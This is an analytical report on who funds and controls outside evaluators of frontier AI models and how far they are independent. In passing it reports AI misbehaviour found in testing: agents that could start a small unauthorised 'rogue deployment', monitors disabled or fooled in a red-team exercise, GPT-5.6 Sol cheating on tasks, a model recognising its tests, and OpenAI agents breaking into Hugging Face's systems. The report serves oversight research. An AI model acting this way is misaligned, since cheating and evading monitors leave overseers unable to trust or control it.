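The largest sums involve the consultancy Accenture. In September 2026 Anthropic chose it to embed evaluators at Anthropic, where they will test models and safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Faculty, a specialist AI company that Accenture now owns, will lead the work.

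The $2 billion in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the sum of the two companies' expected investments. These figures give an idea of scale but don't reveal the price of an evaluation, because they are investments rather than fees. Accenture's half averages $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its record six months. Accenture presumably expects to recover its investment by selling evaluation to other clients too.

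Accenture is also an important Anthropic customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A harsh report could therefore complicate its relationship with Anthropic both as an evaluator and as a customer. However, a firm of Accenture's size could easily survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fees, which isn't true of most specialists.

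Other companies, such as the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, test AI for the businesses that use it. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. These concerns, like those of other business customers, overlap only partly with the dangers that METR and SecureBio look for.

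| Evaluator | Legal form | Disclosed funding | Cash from frontier developers | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | About $17 million in 2024, $71 million in commitments in 2026 | None | Research, advice to the European AI Office |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | API credits from six companies | None | Research and advocacy on auditing |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Over $30 million from several funders | At most 10% of revenue | Safety research and events |
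| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Seed investment, some donations | Amount not public | Monitoring of coding agents |
| Irregular | Venture-backed company | $80 million in 2025 | Amount not public | AI security |
| Accenture | Consultancy | At least $1 billion of its own over five years (planned) | Anthropic pays, amount not public | Consulting across many industries |

### What the developers say about payment

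OpenAI pays its outside assessors in cash, in subsidised use of its models, or both. Its promise that no payment depends on the results removes the most direct pressure on assessors, but they still have a reason to please OpenAI if they want another contract.

OpenAI's contract excerpts let evaluators reuse their work for research, publication and teaching, but only if the use isn't commercial. An evaluator that had spent months studying a model's weaknesses couldn't rely on that clause to sell a fuller report to a bank or an insurer, so it would have to recover the whole cost from OpenAI or from donors. The Decoder suggests that business customers and insurers could push developers towards outside audits without a government mandate, but terms like these would limit what an evaluator could sell them directly.

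Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It says the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets the second requirement depends on how easily it could replace Claude Code with a competitor's tool.

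Neither developer discloses the price of a typical evaluation, so a new evaluator can't easily tell what its competitors charge. Outsiders also can't check whether lenient evaluators earn more than strict ones.

### A few buyers and a few sellers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the private side of the market as a small number of specialists, naming METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Each concentrates on particular risks, so they compete less directly than the list suggests. A developer that wants tests for both deception and biological danger needs two different evaluators, and may have only one or two well-known candidates for each test.

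The number of evaluators is growing. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, had twelve members by November 2026, and Anthropic was in early talks with several more potential evaluators, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and other developers have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

There are even fewer buyers. METR has run trial risk assessments with five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its published work is more concentrated. Between October 2025 and November 2026, its list of updates includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and systems, and three of OpenAI's. If an evaluator's income were split in the same proportions, 70% of it would come from one client.

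Developers can often choose to do without an outside evaluator, which weakens the bargaining power of even a specialist with no close competitor. Under its safety framework, OpenAI commits to outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for its commitment to have outsiders replicate its evaluations. OpenAI commissions more outside testing than the framework requires, but it could stop without breaking its own rules.

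Before they can earn anything, new evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and developers prefer people they already trust. Open Philanthropy, a large donor now called Coefficient Giving, warned in a call for proposals that growing security requirements would make access even harder. METR's experience shows why developers are cautious. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

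Technology can lower one of these barriers. AVERI tested Gemini inside a sealed computing environment, so Google couldn't read the test questions and AVERI couldn't copy the model. The extra computing cost was under 5%. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and from people checking each other's code, which a newcomer would have to pay for before running any tests.

A small supplier also risks having its clients copy its product. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes Coordinal Research, a safety start-up whose tools became redundant when frontier developers released similar features. Coefficient Giving had declined Coordinal's request for $1 million. The start-up's founder described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them".

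### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving recommends grants mainly on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies 30% to 40% of tracked funding for AI safety research. The estimate is rough, partly because the essay gives $336 million as the total both for AI safety grants since 2017 and for grants to all causes since 2011. But the concentration of funding isn't seriously disputed, since Coefficient Giving itself has said that the field needs more funders.

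Relying on one large donor is risky even if the donor never interferes. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests methods for controlling AI, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million that year, mostly from savings. Part of the drop in revenue may be due to accounting, since American nonprofits generally record a firm multi-year grant as revenue when the donor promises it. But Redwood's reserves also shrank from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, which would make most organisations hesitate to hire.

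If a developer loses an evaluator to a funding gap, it can wait for another one, but the evaluator may lose staff who took years to train. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, recipients lost about $32 million a year in AI safety grants, which they could not have predicted from the quality of their own work.

A dominant donor also influences which evaluators exist. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Coefficient Giving job advertisement from May 2026 described a plan to identify gaps in the field, recruit founders and create new organisations to fill them. That could bring in evaluators for neglected risks much faster than waiting for applications. It also makes the views of a few dozen grantmakers very important.

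### Donors who own shares in developers

The dispute about METR concerns where its donors got their money. In September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei suggested METR as an embedded evaluator, Bass (2026) accused METR of depending on Anthropic's success. He argued that Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares, that their value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that Good Ventures funds most of the organisations around METR. He concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

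That conclusion misdescribes METR's accounts. METR takes no money from Anthropic, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears among the donors it lists by name. SE Gyges makes a more careful case, tracing $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. If that grant is part of the $71 million, it accounts for about 14%. SE Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

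A second indirect link is through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, on whose recommendation METR receives money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the fund's backers, led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021 and has observed its board meetings.

Ties like these could give a donor a financial motive to favor lenient evaluations. On Bass's figures, a report that reduced Anthropic's value by 1% would cost Good Ventures $77 million on paper, more than all of METR's new commitments. This would affect an evaluation only if the donor put the value of its shares ahead of the safety work it funds, and METR believed that future grants depended on going easy on Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* looked at another link, through Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It found no evidence that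 his job had directly influenced grants.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, consistently ranks Anthropic first among AI companies for safety practices. Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. But SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score several times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, which counts against simple favouritism. The top ranking could reflect bias or better practices, and outsiders can't tell which without repeating the assessment.

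Bass also claims that the same donors pay for exaggerated warnings about AI, which supposedly help Anthropic by encouraging regulation that suits it. On that view, a lenient report protects Anthropic's shares and an alarming one promotes its political aims, so the reports' findings can't be used to test the accusation.

Bak-Coleman's argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone having behaved badly. The test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the AI Evaluator Forum's members, many of whom share donors and former colleagues with AI companies. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected those companies. He anticipates the objection that some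 donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and replies that the public will judge the structure rather than the individuals.

His point matters more in this market than in one where buyers could judge quality. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate of the risk, and the evaluator has a detection rate of 0.6. A clean report lowers that estimate to 9.1% if the reader trusts the evaluator fully, but only to 12.1% if the reader thinks there is a 25% chance that it would suppress a problem it found. The report therefore loses more than a quarter of its value to the suspicious reader, even if the evaluator is completely honest.

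METR guards against conflicts of interest by refusing company money, banning gifts from developers' employees and disclosing conflicts that it can't remove. These rules deal well with direct payments, but they will be harder to apply if Anthropic's seven co-founders carry out their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates could reach $37.8 billion. METR could refuse a gift that one of them directed. It would have more trouble deciding whether to accept a grant from a pooled fund that had received their money but whose grants they didn't control.

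### People who move between developers and evaluators

Many evaluators used to work at the companies they now examine. Brundage came to AVERI from OpenAI. Page Hedley runs Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Hedley was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. An Anthropic employee left for METR in 2026. Apollo's first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher.

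Family and social ties add to the problem. METR helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. METR also disclosed in a report that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors, if applied to AI evaluators, would force many people with such ties to step aside.

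AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that former developers are well suited to judging what models can do. An evaluator that hired no one who had worked at a frontier company would probably detect less, because few other people know how these systems are built and where problems are easily missed.

People who leave a developer, sell their shares and join an evaluator bring knowledge and have little left to gain from leniency. Evaluation staff who hope for a much better-paid job at a developer have more reason to be lenient, though finding a subtle flaw may impress a future employer even more. Evaluators could reduce this risk by making staff wait before joining a company they had recently assessed, but that would make evaluation jobs less attractive.

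### Do better evaluators earn more?

METR's record is the best reason to doubt that the market ignores quality. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic later commissioned more reviews, and in October it began giving METR employee-like access. The same month, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses. Finding problems evidently didn't end either relationship, and donors gave METR far more money than before.

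But developers want to hear about weaknesses in a monitoring system, as they do about the flaws that bug bounties uncover. A report arguing against releasing a profitable model would be a harder test of whether developers reward good work. METR's list also can't show what happened to evaluators that upset a client and disappeared from public view.

Developers may rehire an evaluator for reasons other than the quality of its work. METR already has the security arrangements, contracts and working relationships that a new evaluator would need, so a developer might rehire it even if a competitor were somewhat better at finding problems. The system-card map shows the same evaluators recurring across developers, which would be expected if developers rewarded quality, but also if trusted evaluators were scarce.

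Grants are no easier to interpret as a measure of quality. Redwood's revenue fell by more than 99% in a year, and nobody has suggested a comparable fall in the quality of its work. Donors can read published research and talk to experts, which probably helps them avoid hopeless applicants, but like developers, they have no measured detection rates to compare.

When developers choose evaluators, they mention qualities other than a record of finding problems. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it emphasised the firm's understanding of how businesses use AI. Some officials in Washington worry mainly about whether evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Curi describes a race to decide who will be "anointed", in which evaluators compete more on trust than on accuracy.

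Developers also have some control over evaluators' reputations. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers decide who gets access and whose results to feature in system cards, and argues that they have used moderately frightening results to their own advantage. A finding that a model is impressively dangerous can also serve as publicity for its developer, but a finding of careless safeguards does not, so an evaluator who specialises in examining safeguards may find it harder to become well known.

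A few evaluators with strong reputations can now raise a great deal of money and get repeat work, so the evidence doesn't show that quality goes unrewarded. But it also doesn't show that an evaluator would earn more by spending another $1 million on a particular evaluation and catching more flaws as a result. No published data connect fees, grants or contracts to detection rates. Such data would be hard to collect while fees are confidential and hardly anyone tests evaluators with planted flaws.

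Apollo has run into this problem while proposing a new service that would have outsiders examine a model's training as well as the finished product. It doubts that developers would buy these assessments as help with debugging. Developers already look for faults that make a product less useful, and their own engineers are better placed to find them. Developers have the least commercial reason to investigate the faults that most need outside scrutiny.

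## Reports from individual evaluations: access, time and independence

METR takes no money from developers, but they still have influence over its work through access to their models. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists since March 2023, it did 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. An evaluator can also test an American model without permission once it is on sale. By then, however, the developer has already decided to release it, and customers rarely see a model's unedited reasoning or get a version with fewer safeguards.

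A developer that dislikes a report can refuse to share its next model. A serious finding therefore puts an evaluator's future reward at risk, the opposite of a bounty, which pays for such findings. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies share their private models voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side".

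### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they used internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

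Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. The report also drew on METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which a researcher played a misbehaving AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. An evaluator who could only send prompts to a model would not have learned either of these things.

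The process had three steps:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its private information METR could publish.
3. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on the draft but not block it.

A company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of any information. It could therefore have read METR's private findings about itself and then dropped out without readers knowing it had taken part.

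Silent withdrawal can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose that one developer in five has a serious problem, that the evaluator finds 60% of these problems, and that half of the developers with a finding withdraw. The published report would show problems at 6.4% of the remaining developers, although the evaluator had found them at 12% of those it examined. The pilot had only four companies, so one withdrawal would have removed a quarter of them.

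METR acknowledged that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the design of the pilot and some smaller judgements. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises.

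Even a fully independent evaluator might leave out weak claims of little relevance. Avoiding comparisons seems more harmful, because customers and insurers need them to reward a safer developer. If a report describes risks across four companies without showing which one manages them best, none of the four will gain much business by managing them better.

METR's account is good evidence that the need for access can change how an evaluator works, but it can't show how often this changes a finding. A run of reports without interference wouldn't settle the question either. If developers interfered with one evaluation in ten, there would be a 35% chance of seeing no interference in ten evaluations. METR published about that many reviews and tests of Anthropic and OpenAI in the past year. Published reports are also a biased sample, because a developer could interfere most effectively by preventing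 a report from being published.

### How much time evaluators get

Developers also decide when testing starts. The table uses miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list from system cards and evaluators' reports, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table includes government institutes because they also depended on developers' invitations.

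| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research, UK institute | Less than 1 week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
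| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 working days are often necessary for a substantially new system. Of the evaluations listed, only GPT-5's reaches that figure, and only counting from the day METR first got access, four weeks before release. Many developers don't disclose testing times, so the list may not be typical. In a late 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Google DeepMind reported giving an evaluator three to five weeks, and xAI more than five. Neither company named its evaluators, so those figures are hard to check.

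A short testing window can prevent an evaluator from giving a formal assessment, as happened with Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first version of the model on January 24 and a second on January 26. It found that the model often recognised its tests, and it expected that the further experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5 and disclosed Apollo's decision in the system card.

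Other testers told Axios that they sometimes got days where they used to get weeks. Researchers often have to share a single connection to the model, and they reach its usage cap before they can run large tests. Chan thinks that testing time is short and access is limited because evaluators depend on companies' goodwill.

The thorough evaluation costed earlier would need six people for eight weeks. Doing the same work in one week would take 48 people, more than METR's entire staff of about 35. It would also require running 3,000 agent tasks of 10 million tokens each, or about 50,000 tokens a second continuously. If a usage cap allowed only 300 of those runs, the evaluator could expect to see only failures that occur at least once in 100 runs, rather than once in 1,000. A developer that limits time or usage can therefore make an evaluator less likely to detect failures, perhaps unintentionally,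 even if it never changes the evaluator's report.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. If so, even a long testing period just before release would be too late to prevent that harm.

### Who controls the published report

The terms of METR's reports varied considerably during 2026.

| Report | What the developer could do | What happened, according to METR |
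|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Withhold private information or withdraw silently, but not block the public report | Companies removed some interesting details; METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review and approve METR's post | METR didn't change its conclusions or tone |
| Anthropic's misalignment risks, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes |
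| Research speed at Anthropic, November | Redact any private information, though METR could disclose that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the right to approve a report matters even if the developer doesn't misuse it. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task the model could complete, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

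METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information, although the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review only for confidentiality and intellectual property. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

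Anthropic's wider powers over the October review also seem to have made little difference. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. But their work was fairly light, and they had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had less to disclose that could trouble the company.

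The November assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. At the rate used earlier of $8,000 per person per week, their time would have cost about $220,000. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

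Readers can't examine most of the best evidence for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and it is partly about safety. But the evidence that best explains why Anthropic is speeding up is likely also the evidence its competitors most want, so redactions made for that reason would tend to remove the most informative evidence, even if Anthropic had no wish to hide a risk.

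METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This improves on the spring pilot, in which companies could remove details without readers knowing. Readers who know that evidence is missing can at least put less weight on the conclusion.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

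METR has disagreed with Anthropic on larger questions as well. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did "not adequately support" its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey it cited was small and poorly suited to measuring overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These reviews are evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic tells it, though none of them opposed the release of a profitable model.

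Other evaluators may have less control over how the public learns of their work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind's outside testers chose their own methods but gave their data and analyses to the company, whose experts rated how severe the problems were and wrote the internal reports. OpenAI decides what its system cards include from outside reports, though evaluators can check its summaries for accuracy. Once a model is released, evaluators can publish tests of the public version without OpenAI's approval, so OpenAI has the most control over what they learned before the release.

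### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

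METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much stricter on Anthropic than those for the November assessment, which still let it redact any private information. The difference in practice will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories.

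Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and question the people who build it, so they don't have to fit all their work into the week before launch. METR had argued that evaluators needed this sort of access to tell whether models were behaving better or had only learned to avoid detection. Its test of GPT-5.6 Sol found fairly obvious misbehaviour, which METR considered partly reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had also caught such behaviour. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, an evaluator without access to internal systems would struggle to tell whether the model was behaving better or had become better at hiding it.

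But deeper access also gives the developer more leverage over the evaluator. An evaluator that has spent months learning Anthropic's systems loses more if Anthropic ends the arrangement than one that has sent prompts for a week. Similarly, in DeAngelo's account, financial auditors have a reason to keep a client because they have invested in learning about it. An AI safety evaluator has a reason to stay even if it is unpaid, because it gains knowledge and influence.

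Embedded work is also hard for others to check. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. A second team could repeat METR's work only if Anthropic let that team see the same systems and records. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, so one evaluator could in principle check another's work if their assignments overlapped.

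### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on how developers should treat embedded evaluators. The table compares the five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) with METR's October arrangement at Anthropic.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
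| Evaluators are independent, have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer, and accept no reward that depends on their findings | METR publishes its own findings and takes no cash, but uses free tokens |
| Developers admit several expert organisations and let them share disagreements | Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture |
| Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, with time-limited redactions for a few critical interests, and can speak directly to the board | No veto, and redactions only in set categories |
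| Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on continued funding | Donors fund METR, but Anthropic still controls access |
| Evaluators have the same relevant access as senior staff who assess risk | Roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors |

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture fits the first condition less well. Anthropic announced it on September 18, the day the letter came out. Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code looks like the kind of "other significant commercial business" that the letter would rule out. Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which could gain work if developers excluded large consultancies. These signatories therefore have a financial interest in the condition, though that doesn't make it wrong.

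The ban on rewards that depend on findings would stop a developer from paying extra for a clean report, and it would also rule out bounty pay. It is less clear whether it would rule out vigilant pay or accuracy payments like Gujarat's, because both can reward a correct clean report as well as a correct finding. A rule that banned pay based on whether findings are favourable, but allowed pay based on whether they are accurate, would allow both schemes.

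The ban also covers any "other reward", which could include access to the next model. The letter says developers shouldn't retaliate against evaluators, but the protections it names concern lawsuits and funding. It doesn't specify how an evaluator could keep its access after upsetting a developer. A fixed term of access that the developer couldn't end early would help, though the evaluator would still need the developer to renew it.

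### Is an embedded evaluator a meaningful check?

In September, after Amodei had suggested METR as an embedded evaluator, SE Gyges argued that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges objected partly to METR's funding and social ties, but also to its lack of authority, an objection that would apply even to an evaluator with neither problem. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and METR's only power is to publish. Amodei and Anthropic have compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and bank supervisors have legal authority.

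SE Gyges also thinks METR is far too small, since Anthropic employs thousands of people. Six evaluators couldn't observe most of what happens there. They might still do useful work by choosing a few important questions, as METR did in its eleven-week assessment, but that would be closer to a series of investigations than to continuous supervision.

METR agrees with part of this criticism. It warned about the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation three months before SE Gyges's essay, and wrote that the spring pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". METR and SE Gyges disagree mainly over whether an evaluator without authority is still worth having.

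Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that it is, though she was giving her own views and wasn't replying to SE Gyges directly. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she says developers' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge the evaluators' reasoning. Developers would then find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

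This could make an evaluator's quality easier to judge, because readers could see how thoroughly it had investigated and whether its conclusions followed from the evidence. It also gives an evaluator a reason to be thorough that doesn't depend on the developer's approval. But it works only to the extent that developers allow publication. Cotra acknowledged that redactions would make perfect transparency impossible. Six weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outside scientists had to rely on METR's judgement for some of the most important parts of the assessment.

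SE Gyges suggests that METR could answer some of the doubts about its independence by hiring an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The review would cost little compared with METR's budget and wouldn't need a developer's permission, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement. SE Gyges argues that Anthropic could have addressed this by signing a legal agreement that gave an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such a contract could, for example, require Anthropic to explain publicly why it had ended an evaluator's access, which would discourage it from doing so even without a new law.

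## Laws and proposals on who pays and who chooses

As of December 2026, no American law requires a frontier developer to hire an outside evaluator. The European Union comes closest to such a requirement, and Illinois has passed a law that will impose one from 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of the year. All three arrangements let the developer choose who examines it.

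### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test these models.

The Code has two exceptions to outside evaluation. A developer can skip it if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. A developer can also go ahead without an evaluator if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

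The second exception could matter a great deal because some tests have only one or two well-known candidates to run them. A developer that offers a week of access and a low fee may be able to say truthfully that no good evaluator wants the job. The European Commission can challenge that claim, and it has had the power to fine developers under the Act since August 2026.

Under the Code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what these terms mean in practice. On their reading, black-box access with minimal information already counts as best practice and might suit a minor update. Grey-box access would suit a model with much greater abilities, and white-box access a release decision that depends on the results.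 Because developers decide what access evaluators usually get, a standard based on usual practice puts little pressure on them to offer more.

### State laws

California and New York require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Neither requires an independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

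Illinois used the same template and added an audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. A developer that meets these thresholds later has 90 days to comply.

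The developer pays the auditor, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) notes that the payment can't depend on the results. This rules out bounty pay and bonuses for clean reports. On a broad reading, it might also stop a developer from reclaiming the fee from an auditor that missed something. An auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please its client.

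Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the full report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. A developer therefore can't keep an unfavorable audit secret. But Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" or evidence in lawsuits, which gives developers another reason to prefer an auditor who finds little.

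The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own published framework, which is different from testing a model. If that framework calls for weak tests and the developer runs them faithfully, the auditor could honestly report that the developer complied. New York City's experience suggests that scope matters. Its 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

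The penalties in Illinois are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A developer that cares about its reputation will probably comply anyway, but the fine alone wouldn't justify paying an extra $1.15 million for a thorough evaluation.

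### The White House accord

Congress has not passed a similar requirement. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord instead.

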